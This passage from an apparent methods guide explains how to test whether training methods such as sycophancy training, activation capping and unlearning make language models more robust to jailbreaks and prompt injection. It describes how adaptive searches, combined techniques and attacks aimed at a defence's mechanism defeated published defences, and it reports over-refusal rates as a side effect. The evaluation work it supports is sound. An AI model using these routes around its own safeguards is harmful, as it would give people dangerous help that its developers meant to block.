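The matched control is more informative if it replaces the user's suggestion with a neutral sentence, such as the user mentioning that they are revising for an exam. The model would still learn to ignore irrelevant text, but it wouldn't learn to resist pressure. Training on the same questions with no added sentence would be less useful. For BCT, this would teach the model to give answers it already gives, so it should change little. For ACT, the clean and wrapped prompts would be identical, so the loss would be zero from the start and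 training would not change the model.

The nearest existing evidence comes from Gautam and colleagues, whose sycophancy-trained Gemma hardly improved on ClearHarm. They trained it by matching activations inside the model but used BCT for their jailbreak model, so the two models differ in more than their training data. Transfer from jailbreaks to sycophancy was clearer, with training on jailbreaks alone reducing the effect of a user's wrong suggestion to 42% of its original size. That doesn't make transfer from sycophancy to jailbreaks likely, because the jailbreak data could teach the model to ignore many kinds of framing, while the sycophancy data covers only one.

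### The on-policy follow-up

BCT collects the model's answers once, before training begins. Han and colleagues suspected that this makes a model memorise the surface of its training examples, and they developed on-policy consistency training (OPCT) as an alternative. At each step, the model writes new responses to the wrapped prompt. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the clean prompt, then scores every token in them. The training reduces

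$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $\tilde{x}$ is the wrapped prompt and $x$ the clean one, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_T$ the frozen copy. The value is large when the model writes something that the original would have been unlikely to write without the jailbreak.

Han's team also trained on jailbreak pairs, built from 100 harmful requests, so their results again concern a second use. On fixed jailbreaks, BCT and OPCT performed about equally. Neither let through more than 4.1% on any of three models, compared with 32% to 38% before training. Their adaptive attacker revealed a difference:

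| Model | No training | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These rates cover 83 requests. The paper's abstract and running text give other figures for BCT, so the size of its disadvantage is uncertain.

BCT's ASR of zero on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, shows why ASR should be read alongside a measure of how useful the model still is. After BCT, the model's accuracy fell to single digits on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following, and it refused many more harmless requests. Han and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer was specific and convincing, and the damaged model may have been unable to write such an answer on any topic.

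OPCT looks better in these results, but Han and colleagues did not match the training budgets. Training the three BCT jailbreak models took about 0.3 hours in total, while the three OPCT models took about 16. BCT used one response per prompt, whereas OPCT generated three or eight at every step, and the learning rates differed by a factor of ten. Some of OPCT's advantage could therefore come from more training or better settings. A fair control would give BCT the same number of responses and a similar amount of tuning. The researchers also did only one final run for each combination of model and method, so it is unknown how much the results would vary with the seed.

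### The dispute over "privacy for free"

A faulty comparison once made a method's side benefit for privacy look far larger than it was. Dataset condensation reduces the computation needed for training by replacing a large set of images with a much smaller synthetic set, perhaps 1% of the size, that should train a model almost as well. Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022) claimed in *Privacy for Free* that condensation also protects the people whose data went into the original set. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

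The attack is membership inference, in which someone with access to a trained model tries to work out whether a particular image was in the training data. A successful attack could reveal, for instance, that a person had visited the shop whose cameras supplied the images. The usual measure is the attacker's advantage, $2 \times (\text{accuracy} - 50\%)$, which is zero for random guessing and 100% for an attacker who is always right.

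Dong and colleagues tested condensation on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Their main method matches the average features of the synthetic images to those of the real ones. The attacker's advantage under this method was 1.06%, with an uncertainty of 1.20 points. It was 92.8% for their naive baseline, a model trained on a random 1% of the real images.

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, showed that these two numbers came from different tests. For condensation, the attacker classified images from the whole collection, half of which belonged to the original training set. For the baseline, half of the attacker's images were ones the model had been trained on, which are by far the easiest to recognise. The model was never trained on the other 99% of the training set, so it could reveal almost nothing about those images. When Carlini and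 colleagues tested the baseline under the same rules as condensation, the attacker's advantage was 1.6%. Condensation had no statistically significant benefit over throwing away 99% of the data.

Dong and colleagues had disclosed that they changed the attack setting slightly, and their paper contained other warning signs. When they started condensation from real images and attacked only those images, the attacker's advantage was 64.2% on CIFAR-10. On a set of clothing pictures it was 83.7%, compared with 21.0% for the random subset. They also trained models on pictures from an ordinary image generator with no privacy protection, and the attacker's advantage against these models was also about zero. If an unprotected method passes the test as easily as the proposed one, passing it is weak evidence of protection. Dong's team noted that the generator's pictures could themselves reveal who was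 in its training data.

Carlini and colleagues don't report how accurate the random-subset model was, and condensation may well make better use of the same number of images. It then has to compete with methods designed for privacy. The standard one is differentially private training (DP-SGD), which limits how much any single record can affect each training step and adds random noise. It guarantees, apart from a tiny allowance, that for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

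$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P(M(D') \in S)$$

where $M$ is the training procedure. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. The rebuttal compares the methods on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Accuracy | Guarantee | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condensation | 59% | none | 1.06 ± 1.2% |
| DP-SGD, same network | 61% | ε = 8 | 2.8 ± 0.8% |
| DP-SGD, same network, very weak privacy setting | 77% | none in practice | 3.0 ± 1.0% |
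| DP-SGD, two earlier studies | 64% and 66% | ε = 2 | below 0.8% |

The privacy protection certainly reduced accuracy, since models trained on all the data exceed 96%. Carlini and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD is better in every respect. The two earlier studies support this conclusion, but when DP-SGD used the same network as condensation, it had a somewhat higher attack advantage, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to measurement error. The table also omits the compute needed for training, which condensation was invented to reduce. A developer who cares mainly about compute would want that figure too.

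Dong's team had made its own comparison with private methods, using an "empirical" $\varepsilon$ of 2.30 calculated from the success of one attack. They cautioned that this was not equivalent to a true $\varepsilon$, but still set it beside the guaranteed values of other methods. An attack gives only a lower bound on the privacy loss, and a better attack could raise it. An average can also hide people who are completely exposed. Carlini and colleagues give the example of an overall estimate of 0.2, which would look excellent even if the attacker could identify members of a particular tenth of the dataset with certainty.

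They demonstrated the danger with two specially built datasets. One contained a single image of a certain class, and the other contained that image and one more. After condensation, an attacker could tell every time which dataset a model came from. A method with a meaningful guarantee would have made the two hard to distinguish.

The mathematical argument for condensation had problems too. Dong and colleagues proved that removing one record has an effect of order $|S|/|T|$ on the trained model, where $|S|$ and $|T|$ are the sizes of the synthetic and original sets. The proof covers a simplified version of the method, using linear feature extractors, in which each synthetic image works out as

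$$s_i = s_i' - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j' + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j$$

where $s_i'$ is the image that condensation starts from, $m$ is the number of synthetic images and the $x_j$ are the $n$ originals. All this does is shift the starting images so that their average matches the average of the real data. If the starting images are a random sample of the real ones, the averages are already close and almost nothing changes. If they are random noise, they remain noise around a new average. A model would learn no more from the shifted images than from the unshifted ones, so the theorem describes a form of condensation that nobody would use.

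The proof also assumes that training produces models at random, with each model's probability falling exponentially as its total loss on the training data rises. Carlini and colleagues recognised this as the exponential mechanism, a standard way of achieving differential privacy. A training procedure that worked like this would be private even on uncondensed data.

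## Choosing which attacks to include

Suppose a method reduces the success rate of role-play attacks from 60% to 30% but has no effect on attacks that disguise the request in a cipher, which also succeed 60% of the time. On a test set of nine role-play attacks and one cipher attack, the average success rate falls from 60% to 33%. On a set of one role-play attack and nine cipher attacks, it falls only to 57%. A developer can learn little about the method from either average, because each depends mainly on how many attacks of each kind the evaluator included.

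Real attacks can differ even more than this. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) tests a jailbreak defence under 23 conditions and scores the harmfulness of responses on a scale up to 10. The defence reduced the median score for cipher attacks from 9 to 2, but the median was still 8 for an attack that searches at random for an effective suffix. The evaluator should therefore choose attacks that are relevant to the claim and report the results for each kind separately.

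### Starting with plain requests

The set should begin with harmful requests sent without any attack, since an attack matters only if it does better than simply asking. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 harmful requests to eight open models, first plainly and then inside various jailbreaks. They report the difference as a "resilience gap":

$$RG = \text{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

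Here NVR is the share of responses that do not violate the benchmark's safety standard. Unsafe responses rose by 7.57 points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. As with the prefill figures for Gemma, an evaluator should report both rates and the difference between them.

Testers should also send each plain request several times, since a model can refuse once and comply on the next try. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) sent 360 requests about weapons and cyberattacks ten times each to four commercial models. Half the requests were technical, and the other half had an obvious harmful purpose. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the 180 technical requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. No model answered any of the obviously harmful requests. This baseline matters most for attacks that use many attempts. If a plain request works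 2% of the time, 50 tries have about a 64% chance of at least one success, so an automated search with 50 attempts has to succeed more often than that to improve on simple repetition.

The best requests are those that models usually refuse but can answer harmfully. Maple's team started with about 12,000 requests and kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two of 12 systems. They ranked these by how many systems responded safely, and two people then chose 24 for each type of harm from the top 75.

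If a team testing a single method keeps only the requests on which jailbreaks succeed against the original model, the method can appear to reduce jailbreaks even if it has no effect. For example, if a jailbreak works half the time on some request, and the team keeps the request because it worked once, the next attempt will still fail half the time, even on the same model. Tuning the attacks on the original model causes a similar problem, because they may fit that model's quirks and become weaker after any further training. The team can avoid most of this by using other models for selection and tuning, and by comparing the method with a matched control as well as with the original model.

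### Three groups of attacks

The rest of the set follows from the mechanism in the claim. If sycophancy training is supposed to help a model resist pressure from its user, the evaluator needs three groups of attacks:

- *Attacks the method should stop* apply that kind of pressure. The user might insist, flatter the model or claim to be an expert.
- *Attacks the method should not affect* apply no pressure. Examples include ciphers, translations and meaningless suffixes that a search program has found. These are *negative controls*, tests in which the supposed cause of the gain has no way to operate.
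- *Attacks that exploit the mechanism* either get around it or turn it into a weakness. If the user mentions wanting to hurt someone and then asks a question that would otherwise be innocent, a model trained to disregard its user's opinions might disregard this remark too and answer.

The third group is easy to forget because identifying these attacks requires thinking about how the method could backfire. For example, Gautam and colleagues' calmness training taught a model to keep engaging under pressure, and jailbreaks then succeeded more often. *DoubtProbe* (2026) describes a related weakness in defences that rely on a model's interpretation of the prompt. Attackers can change that interpretation through role-play and indirect wording.

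Sometimes the control is a different topic rather than a different attack. If a method removes knowledge of dangerous viruses, every kind of jailbreak should become less useful for questions about viruses, but not for questions about credit card fraud. An attacker could exploit the mechanism by supplying some of the missing knowledge in the prompt or by fine-tuning the model to restore it.

The results from the three groups are most useful together:

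| Attacks it should stop | Negative controls | Attacks on the mechanism | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed less | No change | No change | The gain is specific and fits the proposed mechanism |
| Succeed less | Succeed less | Succeed less | The model refuses more in general, any fine-tuning would have helped, or the mechanism is broader than the team thought |
| Succeed less | No change | Succeed more | The method has exchanged one weakness for another |
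| No change | Succeed less | Any result | There may be a gain, but the explanation is wrong |
| No change | No change | No change | There is no by-product, or the test could not detect one |

When all three groups improve, the matched control and a set of harmless requests help distinguish the possible explanations. Some of the harmless requests should use the same jailbreaks as the harmful ones. Three of the larger models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests, possibly because they refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. If so, they would also refuse harmless requests that use the same jailbreaks.

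A negative control is informative only if it works on the original model, and it should start at roughly the same success rate as the attacks it accompanies. If the pressure attack falls from 60% to 40% and the cipher attack from 6% to 4%, both have lost a third of their success, even though the difference between a 20-point drop and a 2-point drop seems to confirm the mechanism.

### Families of attack

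The claim also limits which attacks make sense to include, because the attacker in the threat model has only certain kinds of access. The estimates below of the resources each attack needs are rough and relative to the other attacks.

| Family | Access needed | Cost | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Chat window | Very low | The model resists someone who copies a known jailbreak |
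| Encodings and other languages | Chat window | Low | Refusal survives a change in how the request is written |
| Role-play | Chat window, sometimes the system message | Low | The model keeps to its rules while playing a character |
| Multi-turn conversation | Chat window that keeps the conversation | Moderate | The model resists a gradual approach |
| Automated search | Many queries to the model | Moderate to high | The model resists someone who learns from each refusal |
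| Gradient-based search | The model's weights, or a similar model's | High | The model resists someone who can use its internals |
| Human testers | Chat window | High, mostly wages | The model resists inventive people for a stated time |
| Changes to the weights | The weights and the means to train them | Low to high, depending on the model's size | The protection survives after the weights become public |

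These families describe how someone makes an attack, not why it works. For example, an automated search can produce a role-play. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts jailbreaks by mechanism, with separate families for impersonation, persuasion and encoding, among others. This helps when testing sycophancy training, because persuasion, unlike encoding, applies pressure. Maple and colleagues assign each attack to one category by its dominant mechanism, so an evaluator can't count it in whichever category suits their claim.

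For fixed attacks, every model should receive the same prompts. *TERM* (2026) does this when comparing defences, so that differences in the results don't come from differences in the prompts. Searches and human testers will use different prompts on different models, but they should have the same budget for each model.

Evaluators who use ciphers or other complicated formats also need to check that the model understands them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that jailbreaks reduced benchmark performance by 33.1% in Claude Haiku 4.5 but by only 7.7% in the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. A small model might therefore withstand a complicated attack only because it can't follow the instructions. Asking it a few harmless questions in the same format would reveal this.

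### Activation capping and persona jailbreaks

Activation capping is a method for keeping a model close to its default character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded a model's activations while it played 275 roles, such as a ghost or a lawyer, and while it answered as its usual self. The difference between the averages gives a direction, the Assistant Axis, along which the model moves when it drifts out of character. Capping then adjusts the activations as follows:

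$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau, \, 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one layer, $v$ is the Assistant Axis and $\tau$ is a threshold. If the model's position along the axis is below $\tau$, the formula moves it up to $\tau$. Otherwise, the minimum is zero and nothing changes.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks, each of which gave the model a persona likely to comply with a harmful question. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time on three open models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. On the two models they capped, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, harmful responses fell by nearly 60% relative to the uncapped rate, with no loss on tests of general ability. If the uncapped rates for these two models were within the range above, roughly 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks still worked.

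The main text reports no jailbreak that works without a persona. Lu and colleagues claim only that capping helps against persona-based jailbreaks, which their evidence supports, but a reader could easily take this as a claim about jailbreaks in general. Even for persona-based jailbreaks, the 60% figure is somewhat optimistic, because they used this kind of jailbreak to choose the threshold and the layers. They were in effect selecting for security, so the security gain is not purely a by-product.

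Without a negative control, it's hard to know whether capping works by restoring the model's character or by making it more cautious about everything. Lu and colleagues have some evidence against general caution. When they pushed activations towards the Assistant end by a simpler method, the models mostly gave harmless answers and refused only slightly more often. But their tests of general ability covered mathematics, knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence, and did not include harmless requests that look harmful.

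Ciphers and meaningless suffixes would be natural controls, as long as they don't move the model out of character. The team could check this by measuring the model's position along the axis during each attack. If a suffix pushes the model below the threshold, it belongs with the attacks that capping should stop.

The formula also leaves attackers a possible way around the method. Capping does nothing while a model stays within its normal range, and Lu and colleagues found that coding tasks and practical how-to questions keep it there. An attacker could therefore pursue a harmful goal through a series of ordinary technical questions. In one of Lu and colleagues' experiments, models that started near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, but the harmful questions were direct ones, which the models usually refuse anyway.

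### Attacks the defence has seen before

If a method was trained without any attacks, every attack in the test is new to it. A team that trains on an attack or uses it to choose settings, as Lu's team did with personas, also needs results on other attack families.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, measured how much this can matter. They trained AlphaSteer, a defence that changes a model's activations to make it refuse jailbreaks, on one, two, three or all six families of attack. They tested it on Mistral-7B, an older open model. The numbers are StrongREJECT scores, which reflect both whether the model refused and how useful a harmful answer is. Lower scores are safer. Bold marks the families used in training.

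| Families used in training | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.3 | 74.7 | 51.3 | 62.9 | 65.5 | 40.6 |
| GCG | **8.8** | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 |
| GCG, AutoDAN | **8.1** | **1.9** | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | **8.4** | **1.5** | **4.2** | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 |
| All six | **8.2** | **1.8** | **3.4** | **7.8** | **7.2** | **6.8** |

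GCG uses gradients to find a suffix, while AutoDAN and GPTFuzz search for effective wording or templates. In PAIR and TAP, another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, and in the few-shot attack, a model writes new attempts from a few examples.

The score for an attack family drops sharply once the defence is trained on that family. AutoDAN, for instance, went from 35.8 to 1.9. Training on other families helped much less. The average for PAIR, TAP and few-shot was 32.8 after training on GCG alone and 29.6 after training on three families, but 7.2 after training on all six.

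Chen and colleagues describe this as a failure to generalise, which is a little too strong, because training on GCG alone lowered the average for those three families by about 42%, from 56.3 with no defence. Some of that reduction may be over-refusal. The version trained on all six families refused 25.6% of harmless borderline requests, while the original model refused 1.7%, but the comparison doesn't include this figure for the other versions.

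The results also show that an attack's family is a poor guide to whether training will transfer to it. Chen and colleagues class GCG, PAIR and TAP together as optimisation-based attacks. Yet training on GCG left PAIR and TAP with more than 60% of their original scores, compared with around half for the other three. To find out whether a gain extends to a certain kind of attack, an evaluator has to test that kind.

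Other defences generalise much better. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a defence that rejected 96.44% of attacks after training on plain harmful requests alone, and 96.58% after training on three families, with about 10% over-refusal in both cases. Chen and colleagues' own defence, which used simulated activations instead of real jailbreaks, averaged 5.3 on Mistral, slightly better than the 5.9 for AlphaSteer trained on all six families. Both defences are purpose-built, so these results don't suggest that sycophancy training would generalise as well, but they show that unfamiliar attacks aren't always harder to stop.

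### Combining techniques

Attackers can also combine techniques. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 techniques, including fictional framings, personas, encodings and scripted follow-up messages, and adapted most of them from public sources. These can form more than 100 million combinations, of which the team tested 1,000 chosen at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area, such as chemical weapons.

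| Model | Random, of 1,000 | Expert, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

For Grok, 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. The expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that the random search had already exposed. Across ten pairs of model and subject area, the random and expert success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. A small team without an expert can therefore use random combinations to find where a model is weak, but not to measure how weak it is.

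Successful attacks may also exist where the tests found none. If the random combinations were representative, finding no successes in 1,000 would show with 95% confidence only that at most about 0.3% of all combinations work, which could still be 300,000 in a space of 100 million. Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adjust to the model's responses, which they expect to be more effective against the most robust models.

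Combined attacks matter when testing for unintended security benefits because a method may block one attack in the combination but not the other. Suppose pressure succeeds 50% of the time, a cipher 40%, and the two together 70%. If sycophancy training stops pressure from having any effect, the combination's success rate should drop to about 40%, the rate for the cipher alone. Testing only pressure would make the method look much more protective than it is against someone who can also use a cipher.

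Random combinations also make it possible to estimate what each technique contributes. Timm and colleagues compare the success rate of combinations that include a technique with the rate of those that don't:

$$\text{lift}_i = \text{ASR}(\text{with } i) - \text{ASR}(\text{without } i)$$

Some techniques had a negative lift, so adding more techniques doesn't always make an attack stronger. A team could calculate the lift for each technique before and after sycophancy training. If the training works by reducing the effect of pressure, the lift from flattery and insistence should shrink, while the lift from encodings should stay about the same. This comparison only works while attacks succeed fairly often, because every lift shrinks as the overall success rate approaches zero.

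### Which public attacks still tell models apart

Plain requests no longer distinguish between most leading models. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), most of them had violation rates close to zero without an attack. One exception was DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, whose rate rose from 11.67% without an attack to 45.33% under jailbreaks. The Claude models stayed near zero in both conditions.

Published jailbreaks still distinguish weak models from strong ones, but they are less effective at distinguishing strong models from each other. Timm and colleagues' combinations clearly separated Grok and Gemini from the other two models, but could not rank the other two against each other. In Maple and colleagues' benchmark, the three models with up to 31 billion parameters had an average resilience gap of about 21 points. The average across all eight models was 7.57, so the five larger ones must have averaged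 roughly zero. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that eight models are too few to say much about the effect of size.

The same thing has happened to many other benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found the best models' scores had bunched closely together on 29 of them. Such a benchmark can still identify a poor model, so an old jailbreak set remains useful as a first check, and a model that fails it doesn't need a test that takes more resources.

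For a by-product claim, though, whether an attack works on the model the team started from matters more than whether it separates the leading models. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, AutoDAN scored 74.7 on the undefended Mistral but 3.0 on Llama-3-8B, so testing a method on Llama with AutoDAN would leave almost no room to see an improvement. Published success rates aren't a safe guide, since Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some of them, partly because newer models are more resistant and partly because studies define success differently. A short trial on the original model, using requests reserved for that purpose, will show which attacks are still worth including.

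### Breadth, depth and a minimum set

A broad set of low-effort attacks can reveal which kinds of attack a method affects, but it can't show that the model would withstand a persistent attacker. A single intensive attack tests that better, but it can't show whether the gain extends to other attacks or whether the proposed mechanism is correct. Most by-product claims include a mechanism, so it makes sense to start with the broad set and then concentrate on the attack with the largest apparent gain, since the claim depends on it most.

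Screening can reduce the work in the broad stage. Timm and colleagues first tried each combination on eight requests per subject area and continued only if at least four worked. An attack with a true success rate of 75% would fail this screen less than 3% of the time, while one with a rate of 25% would pass about 11% of the time. In a by-product test, the team should keep any attack that passes on either the trained model or the control. If it kept only those that passed on the control, it would miss attacks that the method had made more effective.

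Even with screening, their random search cost roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini, judging by the average cost per jailbreak and the number they found. A small research team could manage with much less:

- About 100 plain harmful requests, sent ten times each.
- Two attacks that the method should stop, preferably with different wording and format.
- Two negative controls that succeed about as often on the original model.
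- One attack that exploits the mechanism, written for this method.
- One combination of an attack from the second item with a control.
- About 100 harmless requests inside each of these six attacks.
- One intensive attack, either an automated search or a skilled person with a fixed amount of time, optimised against the method.

Running everything except the intensive attack on the original model, three training runs of the matched control and three of the method takes 15,400 responses in total. That is about a quarter of the 60,000 that Timm and colleagues' first screening stage required for each model. A team that plans to release the weights should also test whether brief fine-tuning removes the gain.

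If this is still too much, the team can drop one attack from each pair, but it should keep at least one negative control.

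## Adapting the attacks to the method and deciding when to stop

A fixed attack can fail only because it is poorly suited to the model. Suppose a team trains a model to ignore irrelevant text, and a well-known jailbreak that uses a three-page role-play stops working. If a two-paragraph role-play still works, attackers can get around the training with a few minutes of editing. A tester who only reruns the published version will miss this.

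### A problem first seen in image classifiers

Researchers met this problem years earlier, when they fooled image classifiers by making small changes to the pixels. One efficient method is to calculate the gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel affects the classifier's error, and then change every pixel in the direction that increases the error. Some defences rounded the pixel values before classifying the image. A tiny change then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for changing the pixels. But images that fool the classifier still exist, and another kind of attack can find them. Researchers call this *gradient masking*.

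Carlini and colleagues note that a defence can disrupt gradients by accident. This is a particular risk when a method is claimed to provide security as a by-product. Any training that changes a model's internals might interfere with an attacker's search, even if it was designed for something else, such as reducing sycophancy.

A tester who suspects masking can estimate the gradient by querying the model many times, or measure the error differently. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and showed the value of changing the error measure. The researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them, so a team that releases its code and trained models helps outside testers a great deal.

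Nasr and colleagues cite that study and a 2020 study led by Florian Tramèr as evidence that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at top conferences. They think language models are tested less well now than image classifiers were a decade ago, because most teams either reuse a fixed list of prompts or run a standard search without changing it.

Part of the reason is that language models are harder to attack automatically than image models. A short program can find attacks on image models far more reliably than a person can. In text, changing one word can alter the response unpredictably, so the gradient is a poor guide. One well-known gradient attack makes about 256,000 queries to find one short suffix. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a critique of the field, that such optimisation is close to random search and that the best attacks now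 often come from human experts.

### What the tester does

In an adaptive evaluation, the tester first works out why the method might stop an attack and how an attacker would respond, which requires knowing how the method works. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A cryptographic key meets both conditions, but a training method fails the first because the developer can't invent a new one after every leak.

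A person or another language model then proposes an attack, sends it to the model under test, sees how close it came to succeeding, and uses that to write the next one. The feedback should be finer than success or failure, because if the model refuses every early attempt, a yes-or-no result doesn't show which attempt to build on. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a separate model grade each attempt from 1 to 10, and they passed the tested model's responses back to the model that wrote the attacks.

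For a by-product claim, the tester has to do this for the matched control too, with the same budget, and then run both sets of attacks on both models. Attacks tuned only to the trained model could hide a security gain over the control.

### Signs of a weak attack

Carlini and colleagues compiled a checklist of mistakes that had undermined evaluations of image classifiers. Most of the checks below come from it, adapted to language models.

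| Warning sign | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The attack rarely works on the original model | The attack contains a mistake, or the model already resists it | Try it on a model that others have already broken |
| Doubling the number of attempts still raises the success rate | The tester stopped too early | Keep doubling until the rate levels off |
| An attacker who can see the model's internals does worse than one who can't | The method has disrupted the search, perhaps by masking gradients | Examine the requests that only the weaker attacker broke |
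| Random attempts succeed where the search fails | The search is following a misleading signal | Change what the search tries to maximise |
| The attack fails even when the tester weakens the method | Something else is blocking it | Turn the method down in steps and see whether success rises |
| Results change a lot from run to run | Chance plays a large part in the search or the responses | Hold the randomness fixed, then try several fresh starts |
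| The search's score rises without any real successes | The search has found a loophole in the scoring | Read the responses |

Weakening the method in steps is especially useful for testing by-products, because most methods have adjustable strength. A team can lower the threshold in activation capping, for example, or save copies of a model at several points during sycophancy training. If a copy that has barely started training resists jailbreaks as well as the fully trained model does, the method isn't the source of that resistance.

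Loopholes in the scoring are common in automated searches. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the search could choose both the attack and the phrase the model was supposed to produce. The search found that repeating a phrase many times makes a model likely to echo it, which earned a high score but did not test the defence. For this reason, they checked every successful attack by hand.

Passing every check doesn't guarantee that an evaluation is sound. Carlini and colleagues expect some useless defences to pass them all, and they point out that some of the strongest defences known in 2019 failed at least one.

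### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

A weak test can make a defence look much more secure than it is. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting their attacks to each one. The defences work by adding instructions to the prompt, retraining the model on examples of attacks, placing a filter before or after the model or, in two cases, using a hidden test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

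MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B trained to resist prompt injection. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions meant to misdirect an assistant as it uses tools such as email. Nasr's team measured 5% with the benchmark's own fixed attack and 96% with an automated search of up to 800 attempts per scenario.

Knowing the defence's design also helped the attack. The defence MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model still takes the same action, MELON treats the action as caused by planted text. The search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% of the time with a full description of it.

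The most useful results for judging by-products are those that include an undefended model:

| Model | Defence | Fixed attack | Search | Median attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MetaSecAlign training | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
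| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting prompt | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

The last column covers only the scenarios in which the search succeeded. An evaluator using the fixed attack would credit MetaSecAlign with a gain of 30 percentage points, while one using the search would credit it with 4. The training raised the median number of attempts from 14 to 37, but an automated search can easily make 23 more attempts.

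The opposite danger arises with GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack never worked on it, even without a defence, so a test based on that attack could not have detected any improvement. Under the search, Spotlighting, which marks the trusted parts of the prompt, seems to have lowered the ASR from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences of this kind add no robustness. That conclusion fits the GPT-5 Mini result less well than their results for Gemini and Llama, where the search still succeeded 99% of the time. But they ran only one search per scenario and report that results varied a lot between runs, so the drop may be partly due to chance.

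They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The comparison favours the people, because many of them could try each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. A small team with one tester therefore shouldn't assume the tester can replace an automated search.

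The study is strong evidence that weak tests mislead, but all 12 defences were built for security, so it doesn't estimate how large by-product gains usually are. It would be surprising if accidental benefits held up better than deliberate ones, though nobody has yet tested enough of them to know. Adaptive attacks also don't defeat every defence. Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the assistant settles its plan before reading any outside text, because their attack would be bound to fail in most scenarios. However, these systems can handle only some kinds of task.

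### Unlearning as a jailbreak defence

Unlearning aims to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. If it works, the model should also resist jailbreaks on the topics covered, since no prompt can make it explain something it doesn't know. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *Eraser*. They trained Llama-2 to make harmful answers less likely, and reported that various jailbreaks succeeded much less often and that the model kept its general abilities.

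They also found that making the model unlearn random text defended well against jailbreaks, although it reduced general performance. Unlearning random text is close to a matched control for unlearning harmful text, so anyone claiming that jailbreaks fail because the knowledge is gone has to rule out that the training damaged the model.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) claimed more broadly in *From Theft to Bomb-Making* that unlearning spreads to harmful knowledge the training never mentioned. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, trained models on 100 chosen at random, and tested them on the other 100. On Llama-3.1-8B, ten hand-written jailbreaks succeeded 67.8% of the time without a defence, 54.3% after ordinary training on refusals, and 0.8% after one of the unlearning methods. The success rate of PAIR, one of the automated searches, fell from 80% to 15%.

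The large difference between unlearning and refusal training suggests that lowering the probability of harmful answers does something that teaching refusals doesn't. Zhang and colleagues attribute the spread to similarities among harmful answers, which often share steps, such as obtaining a false identity, and stock phrases. However, several features of the study limit what it shows about by-products:

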